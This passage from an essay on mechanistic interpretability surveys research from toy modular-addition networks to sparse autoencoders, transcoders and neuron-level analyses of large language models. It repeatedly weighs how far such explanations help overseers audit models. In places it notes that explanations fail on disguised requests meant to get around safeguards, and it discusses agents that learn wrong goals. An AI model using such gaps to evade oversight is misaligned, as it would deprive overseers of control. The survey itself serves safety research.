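The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, this distance is zero, so the method cannot identify the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

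Both complete networks always answered correctly, so they could be told apart by their scores but not by their answers. In the network with fixed attention, once the researchers had isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza algorithm could have mistaken the clock formula for a good but incomplete explanation, when it described the wrong algorithm. Olah's point about sorting, that different procedures can produce the same result, therefore applies to trained networks even on a task this simple.

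Most of the networks used neither method in its standard form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that learned the same task equally well, so an overseer would have to recheck the explanation whenever a developer retrained the model.

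### Hand-written curve detectors

Some early neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, respond to curves with a particular orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the weights to work out how the network builds these neurons from simpler line and edge detectors. They then built a small artificial network using the same ideas, setting its weights by hand instead of training it. Its neurons responded to synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations in approximately the same way as InceptionV1's.

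Building a working copy from scratch is a demanding test of understanding, because someone who had misunderstood the design would be unlikely to get the same responses. But a curve detector is most likely to behave as expected on synthetic curves, so close agreement on them does not establish that InceptionV1 would classify photographs equally well if the hand-made neurons replaced its own.

The list of neurons was also an incomplete account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread over several neurons, and found additional curve detectors that can't be seen by studying one neuron at a time. This does not contradict the explanation of the original neurons, but it shows that researchers can understand every part they have identified and still be unaware of other parts that do similar work.

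### Turning networks into programs

All these explanations took a great deal of human effort. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks. Their system, MIPS, produces a Python program in four stages:

1. Train the smallest network that does the task without errors.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler but equivalent form, and round those that are very close to whole numbers.
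3. Group the network's internal states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce how the network moves from one state to the next and what it outputs.

The older methods for extracting finite-state machines stop after finding the states and transitions, while MIPS also looks for a rule behind them. In a network that adds binary numbers, it found four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program does column addition in binary. It adds the two current digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is at least 2. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones much longer than those in the test set. The proof is a good reason to use the program instead of the network,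 which has passed only a finite number of tests.

The second stage, simplification, makes the program much easier to read. One task was to add the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program with five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and change according to formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are short and do the task, but a reader can identify the task only from the simplified one.

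MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving meant producing a program that was always right. The researchers had excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 are failures to explain networks that worked. They describe two main causes:

- **Noise.** The network's states were almost, but not quite, a clean finite-state machine. A few wrong entries in the table of transitions are enough to prevent MIPS from finding a formula, even when a person could see the pattern.
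- **Continuous values.** Some networks store information in quantities that vary smoothly, so there are no separate states to label. This happened when the task was to report which number had occurred most often so far.

GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest language model at the time of the test, solved 30 of the tasks from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is weak evidence about current language models, but it illustrates that people can often get a program more easily than by training a network and extracting the program from it.

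Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did something similar for transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations match those of a transformer, which selects earlier positions to read from, combines their contents, and transforms the result at each position. The researchers prove that a standard type of transformer can be translated exactly into a RASP program, provided that the component that rescales its activations behaves like a linear function. The exact program is usually far too long to read, so they delete every part that makes little difference to the output and, where they can, replace complicated operations with simple ones such as "find the same symbol".

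The exact translation of a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string was a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning left three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the one with the highest count. The translation of a one-layer transformer for the same task started at 56 lines and ended as an equivalent three-line program.

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. They counted a program as a success if it matched the transformer's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of test strings.

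| Kind of task | Worked on longer strings | Of these, successfully turned into programs | Did not work on longer strings | Of these, successfully turned into programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising simple formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The 90% threshold is lenient, so the pattern across the table is more informative than any single success. The method worked only on transformers that had learned a general solution, and it failed on all six that broke down on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues expected this, because a network that relies on many special cases may have no short program to find. This is a problem for oversight, because unreliable networks most need explaining. A failed extraction could still serve as a warning sign, although extraction also failed on five reliable networks. Huang and colleagues think a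 whole language model is unlikely to fit into a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong in places, as the clock formula was for the pizza network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a stricter test. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. An explanation is better if the proof is shorter and the accuracy it guarantees is closer to the network's actual accuracy.

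"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number that receives the most attention to its output.

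Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that differ in how much of this explanation they use. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The table gives four examples.

| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
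| Also groups small numbers together and considers parts of the network separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same, but combines the parts more crudely | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy relies on how attention works. The network's output depends on a weighted average of the numbers it attends to, so if no single smaller number can make the output wrong, no mixture of them can either. Using this fact makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs use the whole explanation, including the claim that attention depends only on a number's size. Because that claim is only nearly true, their guarantees are much weaker. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were better for networks that fitted the claim more closely.

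The approach failed because of small errors that followed no pattern. The network computes attention by multiplying several tables of weights, and a simple description of each table is only slightly wrong. But unless we know how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for them combining in the most harmful way. That makes the error allowed for many times larger than the real one, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel out in practice. If so, the problem is likely to get worse in networks with more layers.

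The proofs are an inefficient way to measure how accurate these transformers are, since a few thousand random tests would show with high confidence that the accuracy is above 99%. A proof gives certainty, but it is more useful here for grading explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to grade mechanistic explanations of any origin.

Researchers have already settled a disagreement about how small networks combine two shuffles of five objects into the single shuffle with the same effect. There are 120 shuffles, and therefore 14,400 pairs to combine. According to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, a generalisation of adding angles. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded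 that it sorts the shuffles into sets called cosets. For example, all the shuffles that put the same card on top of a five-card pack form a coset. Both groups supported their accounts with experiments.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both accounts had missed (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). The matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the network's neurons correspond to pairs of these points. This explains why one team saw matrices and the other saw cosets. Wu and colleagues turned their account into a proof that guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every question. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

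For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may be wrong, or right but too imprecise for a strong proof. After three attempts, nobody has a verified account of most of these networks, even though each has a single hidden layer and a table of 14,400 entries could replace it. Stander and colleagues had warned that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

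### Language models with few connections

The networks above each do one artificial task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studies networks closer to real language models. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network has less scope to spread a concept over many neurons.

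The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, depending on which one opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was fixed at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

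The circuit that chooses a closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues describe every connection in this circuit. They analysed only three tasks in such detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

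Gao and colleagues' explanation of another circuit led them to a fault. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. It also failed when they placed an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. The fault appeared in the complete model as well as the isolated circuit, and dense models of similar ability also failed when the list was made longer. An overseer could likewise use an incomplete explanation to decide what to test, since the researchers predicted these failures after explaining only a tiny part of one model.

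Like Rudin's readable models, weight-sparse transformers avoid the need to explain a black box afterwards, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a model of a fixed size sparser makes it worse at predicting code, although a larger model can be both sparser and better at it.

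*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up and tested whether single weights can be explained. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be, and the zeros need no explanation. The same does not hold for dense models, including Pythia-70m, a small language model used for comparison. These results make it less likely that the readable circuits were a few lucky finds, but they also confirm how different sparse models are from the ones people use.

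Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. A readable sparse model could therefore help explain a dense one, but these results are early, and a change that has the expected effect does not prove that both models follow the same steps. The researchers suggest building a bridged model for a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception, instead of for everything a large model does. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

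## How much of a large language model has been explained

Gao and colleagues made their models readable by removing most of the connections, but companies do not build chatbots that way. The first difficulty in explaining an existing large model is choosing which parts to explain. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

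### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call a concept stored this way a feature.

Two neurons can hold three features, for example, if the features have these patterns:

A = (1, 0)

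B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer detects a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the products. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Setting negative readings to zero leaves just A. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each have a reading of 0.5. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. That condition is plausible for language, since a typical sentence involves very few of the concepts a model represents.

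Someone who looked at these neurons one at a time would see only mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It takes a list of activations x and computes

f = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than x, and g sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c so that the reconstruction x̂ stays close to x while few features are active. People or other language models then label each feature from the texts that activate it.

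An autoencoder can meet both of these goals and still explain nothing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, points out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly using one active feature at a time, which would in effect make it a lookup table. The feature labels can also be wrong, and the errors are easy to miss. One feature responded to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score because the scoring method hardly penalised false alarms.

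### What the reconstruction loses

The standard test of an autoencoder is to replace the activations at one layer with the reconstruction, let the rest of the model run as usual and measure how much worse its predictions get. The measure is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Many papers convert the result into "loss recovered", which compares the damage with that from setting all the activations at that layer to zero:

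loss recovered = (L_zero − L_autoencoder) / (L_zero − L_model)

Suppose the model's loss is 2, the autoencoder raises it to 3, and zeroing the activations raises it to 13. The loss recovered is 10/11, or 91%, even though the model is much worse: the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%. The score is high because the zeroed model is such a poor baseline. Its loss is higher than the 10.8 produced by guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

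A stricter measure is the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. When OpenAI's researchers put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

Both figures can be true because the last small reductions in loss take most of the training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 2.0, that training it with a tenth of the compute would have given a loss of 2.2, and that the zero baseline is again 13. An autoencoder that raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 would recover (13 − 2.2)/(13 − 2.0) of the loss, which is also 98.2%.

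The GPT-4 figure was the best that the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq knew of in July 2024. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, he guessed that most autoencoders of the time preserved 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. His guess was for one autoencoder at one layer, but tracing a whole computation requires several at once, and their errors can add up. Neel Nanda, who led the study on addition in a circle, agreed that people easily overlook this problem. But he noted that the right conversion to compute is hard to find, and he thought autoencoders might be useful despite the loss.

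Neither measure gives the share of the model's mechanisms that the features capture. One comment in the thread points out that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its output much, because the other 5% could be enough for the most common predictions. Average loss could rise only slightly even if the features miss nearly everything the model does rarely.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also includes a test that comes closer to Rudin's dilemma, because it runs the explanations. The researchers described each feature of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, as a set of short text patterns with wildcards. They then calculated the feature strengths from these patterns alone and put the result into one layer of the model. The model made better predictions with these patterns than with explanations based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Beating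 such explanations is a low standard for a language model, and the patterns are too simple to express most of what a larger model responds to.

### Anthropic's replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, but the model's own layers still compute what comes next. A transcoder replaces part of that computation. It predicts the output of one of the model's MLP layers (the layers of neurons that process each token position separately) from that layer's input, using a larger set of features, few of which are active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a tool for tracing circuits.

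*Circuit Tracing* extends this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the information that reaches layer ℓ, the feature strengths there are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP layer is a sum of contributions from this layer's features and all earlier ones:

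ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

The replacement model uses these predictions in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The researchers built replacement models for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
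| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

In the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. But on prompts like those tested, the bound for the bank's surrogate guarantees very little, because the original could break a given rule half the time even if the replacement never did.

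The researchers therefore base their explanations on a second version, the local replacement model. They run the original on a prompt, record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add the difference back as an error term:

y^ℓ = ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ, where e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ

The local version also copies the original network's attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This exact agreement is no evidence that the explanation is good, because even a transcoder that always predicted zero would achieve it, with the error terms containing the whole answer. The local version also cannot replace the network, because calculating the error terms and attention patterns for each new prompt requires running the network.

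Researchers use the replacement model to trace which features influenced which others. They draw the steps that led to one output as an attribution graph, which includes the error terms as extra nodes that nobody can interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

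Graphs can also show that a researcher's guess was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. Changing those features before the line began changed its last word. The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and find a rhyme at the end. They found this planning ahead in only about half of the poems they examined, and cannot say whether the model did not plan in the others or the transcoder lacked the features to show it.

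Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from these successes, and they say even these cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so a quarter is not the share of the model they have explained.

Some of the failures come from the copied attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it copying the letter next to the correct answer, but not how it identified that answer. Other failures come from the error terms. When a request for malicious software was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused it, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause. The explanation was weakest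 on the kind of input people might use to get around a model's safeguards. An overseer could at least see from the error terms that the explanation was incomplete, which a surrogate without them would not show.

*Circuit Tracing* also measures mechanistic faithfulness, by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the effects point in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The differences build up over later layers, and the sizes of the effects can become completely wrong. The graphs are therefore better for suggesting experiments on the original model than for predicting the results of many changes at once.

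### The dispute over readable neurons

If individual neurons were readable, researchers could avoid transcoders and their errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce tested part of this idea in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and looked for the neurons that make it prefer "are" to "is". To test a set of neurons, they fixed all the others at their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained.

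About 200 of more than 450,000 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoder features required about as many units, but the neurons needed no error terms. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the MLP layer's output, where the last multiplication has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. But these circuits cover only one grammatical choice, in sentences built from four templates.

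The claim became much broader in October 2026, when Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had been wrong about superposition from the start. Nick Cammarata, who helped build the hand-made curve detectors and now works at the AI company Goodfire, had long believed in superposition himself. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It rests on three main observations:

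- **The original examples.** In 2020, Cammarata, Olah and others presented a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly for later neurons to read out again. Cammarata now says that nothing reads out that combination. The neuron for cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), responds to a V shape that both have in common.
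- **Better image networks.** Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with newer design techniques but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of them were. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things. They had broader neurons, such as one for all cars.
- **Language models.** A neuron in current models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

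He thinks many neurons only seem to detect unrelated things because, during training, they expand from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The increase to 90% reflects better tools and newer models, but also different criteria. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. He warns against treating it as precise, and says he included it because early readers wanted a number.

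A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. If a tenfold cut in training compute raises the loss by 10%, as in the invented example above, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to cutting the compute by about half. That is a much smaller cut than for the 2024 autoencoder in GPT-4, but removing weak activations only reduces how much needs explaining, and the remaining activations still have to be explained.

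Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, another language model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. If a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages picked out at that accuracy can be false positives. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the model is right 95% of the time for both kinds of passage. It would find 95 of the 100, but it would also pick out 4,995 passages where the neuron does not fire strongly. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

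Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked at Anthropic, provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is active both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases it adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But to make the model get a fact wrong, the researchers usually had to change many neurons, so understanding one of them would not explain how the model recalls the fact.

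In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. His figure does not strictly conflict with Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of parts that have a recognisable job, because Hilton is describing how far people understand what the parts do together.

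inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons those explanations would have to cover. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and tested 23 models, to see how many neurons each had to keep active per token. These are the results for the four families of models without experts:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
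| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3, compared with 37.9% in the smallest) but many more neurons in total. The study also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Circuits for narrow tasks can be small (200 neurons for choosing between "is" and "are") even when an account of everything the model does for a single token would include hundreds of thousands of neurons.

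The choice of texts used to test an explanation matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It calls for tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers and the disguised request for malicious software both support the case for such tests, because in each an explanation that worked on familiar inputs failed on unusual ones.

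### Explanations of random networks

The label given to a readable neuron or feature may describe a pattern in the text and not anything the model has learned. One way to check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects studies that did this with methods including heat maps of important pixels, sparse autoencoders and the search for circuits. All of these methods produced plausible explanations of the random networks.

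The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 "significant" results.

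*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with its weights randomized. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, but this result disappeared after correcting for the number of tests. However, a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations could partly predict whether a review was positive. A random network still passes on information about its input, so words such as "awful" affect the activations. The classifier shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network computes anything with it.

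The proposed remedy is to repeat every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, and to count a result as a finding only if it clearly exceeds the result for the copy. Researchers can randomise all the weights, or just one block of them to see whether that block matters. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied such a test to classifiers of this kind, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. The paper also recommends stating in advance which questions an explanation should answer, and reporting uncertainty.

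It treats this comparison as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. A large network often contains more than one mechanism that could produce the same behaviour alone. If researchers switch one off, another can take over, and they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. The same problem arose on a small scale when two research groups gave different accounts of how networks combine shuffles, both supported by experiments. Interventions such as the swap from Texas to California are better evidence than labels because they change the model's answer in a way that the explanation predicted, but they do not rule out a second mechanism that nobody looked for.

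### What a complete account would involve

A complete account of a large model would have to describe every unit and how the units affect one another, explain the attention patterns instead of copying them, and leave errors small enough to ignore. It would also have to work for any prompt. *Circuit Tracing* attempts something like this by studying the connections that hold between features on all prompts, but reports that most of these connections are hard to understand.

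The researchers' clearest success was two-digit addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 possible questions. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on this task. Some respond to sums near a certain size, and others act like entries in a table, for example by recognising that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These features may be a good explanation of how the model adds, but anyone who just wanted sums would write a + b instead of running them. Even on this task, the researchers mislabelled several features when they judged them only from examples of text.

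Reading all the labels would be a large but not impossible job. At ten seconds each, the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take one person about 42 working years. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, based on figures from inneratom-ai. Reading two labels per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative, would take one person less than four years, or a team of ten under five months. But knowing all the labels would not be enough to predict what the model will write, because that depends on how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine for every token. In a collection of informal notes from Anthropic, Olah lists this as a separate challenge from superposition. Even after breaking a very large model into understandable pieces, he writes, researchers have to turn the pieces into an understanding of the whole.

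Current explanations would also take more computation to run than the model. A transcoder has to calculate the strength of every feature to identify the few hundred that are active. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token position with 4,096 numbers. For a model of that width, a transcoder with 30 million features would need 30 million × 4,096, or about 123 billion, weights just to read its input, roughly 15 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B has in total. Better designs could reduce this. A much shorter description of the model might also exist, since Rao's theorem does not rule one out, but nobody has found one for a large language model.

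A computer cannot run descriptions in English without something that understands English. Tigges and colleagues used a language model for this. Replacing the largest Gemma 3 in the same way would take more than a million such simulations for every token, each requiring a neural network. *Circuit Tracing* suggests that one day it may be enough for AI systems, instead of people, to understand the features. An overseer who relied on such a system would have to decide whether to trust a second network that nobody has fully explained.

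## Scientific findings taken from networks and used without them

Physicists and doctors usually want only part of what a network has learned. A single new law or early sign of a disease may be enough, and they can test it against real-world evidence even if most of the network remains unexplained.

### Microscope AI

Some researchers want interpretability to make running the network unnecessary. Olah calls this idea microscope AI. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that it was his own reading of Olah's views. Developers would train a network to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah's example is Google Translate, which people normally use for its translations. A microscope would instead show them everything the network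 had learned about languages in order to translate.

The usual alternative is an agent, an AI system that takes actions in the world. An agent that learns the wrong goal in training may do harm before anyone notices. A network that people only study takes no actions, so a wrong goal is far less likely to cause harm, and people can test each finding before they use it. But this protection lasts only while nobody deploys the network, and anyone with a copy could later build an agent from it.

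Microscope AI also avoids much of Rudin's dilemma. In Zhou's terms, it extracts rules *using* a network, so the rules must be right about the world but need not match the network. If the explanation is incomplete, people learn less than they could have, but they don't rely on the parts of the network they don't understand.

One objection is that knowledge alone can't do a job such as answering thousands of customers a day, which requires running software. Olah agreed that microscopes probably could not compete with agents, and he put more hope in using interpretability to audit models. He thought microscopes might still be workable if machine-learning researchers changed their priorities, or if the leading group of AI developers was far enough ahead to accept a slower method. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguished competitiveness in training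 a system from competitiveness in what the finished system can do. This objection concerns the second kind.

Another objection is that a skill may not reduce to statements. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and an explanation would not teach anyone else to ride. Olah hoped researchers could translate a whole network into faithful, understandable code, though it might be as large as the Linux kernel. Nobody could hold a program that large in their head, so people would have to run it to benefit from most of it. It would be a readable replacement for the network more than a source of knowledge. Olah also expected networks' concepts to become clearer up to roughly human-level ability and then increasingly alien.

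*From Observation to Insight* (2026) adds that interpretability explains the model, not the world. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to learn the real mechanism behind its data, so the network may rely on something that is only correlated with that mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore treats findings from a network as hypotheses about the world, to be tested with new data or experiments and, where possible, without the model.

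### Formulas from graph networks

The clearest successes are in physics. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used graph networks, which represent objects such as planets as points connected to their neighbours. A small network called the message function takes two objects and computes a list of numbers, the message. The graph network adds up the messages each object receives, and another small network turns the total into a prediction. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since an object's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

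The researchers trained these networks to predict accelerations in simulations whose force laws they knew. To get a formula out, they did the following:

1. Limit the length of the messages, or penalise large numbers in them, so that only a few numbers carry information.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each small network.
3. Use symbolic regression, a program that combines and mutates formulas, to find ones that are both short and accurate.
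4. Put the formulas in place of the small networks and refit their constants to the original data.

For objects connected by springs, the program found this formula for the main number in the message:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

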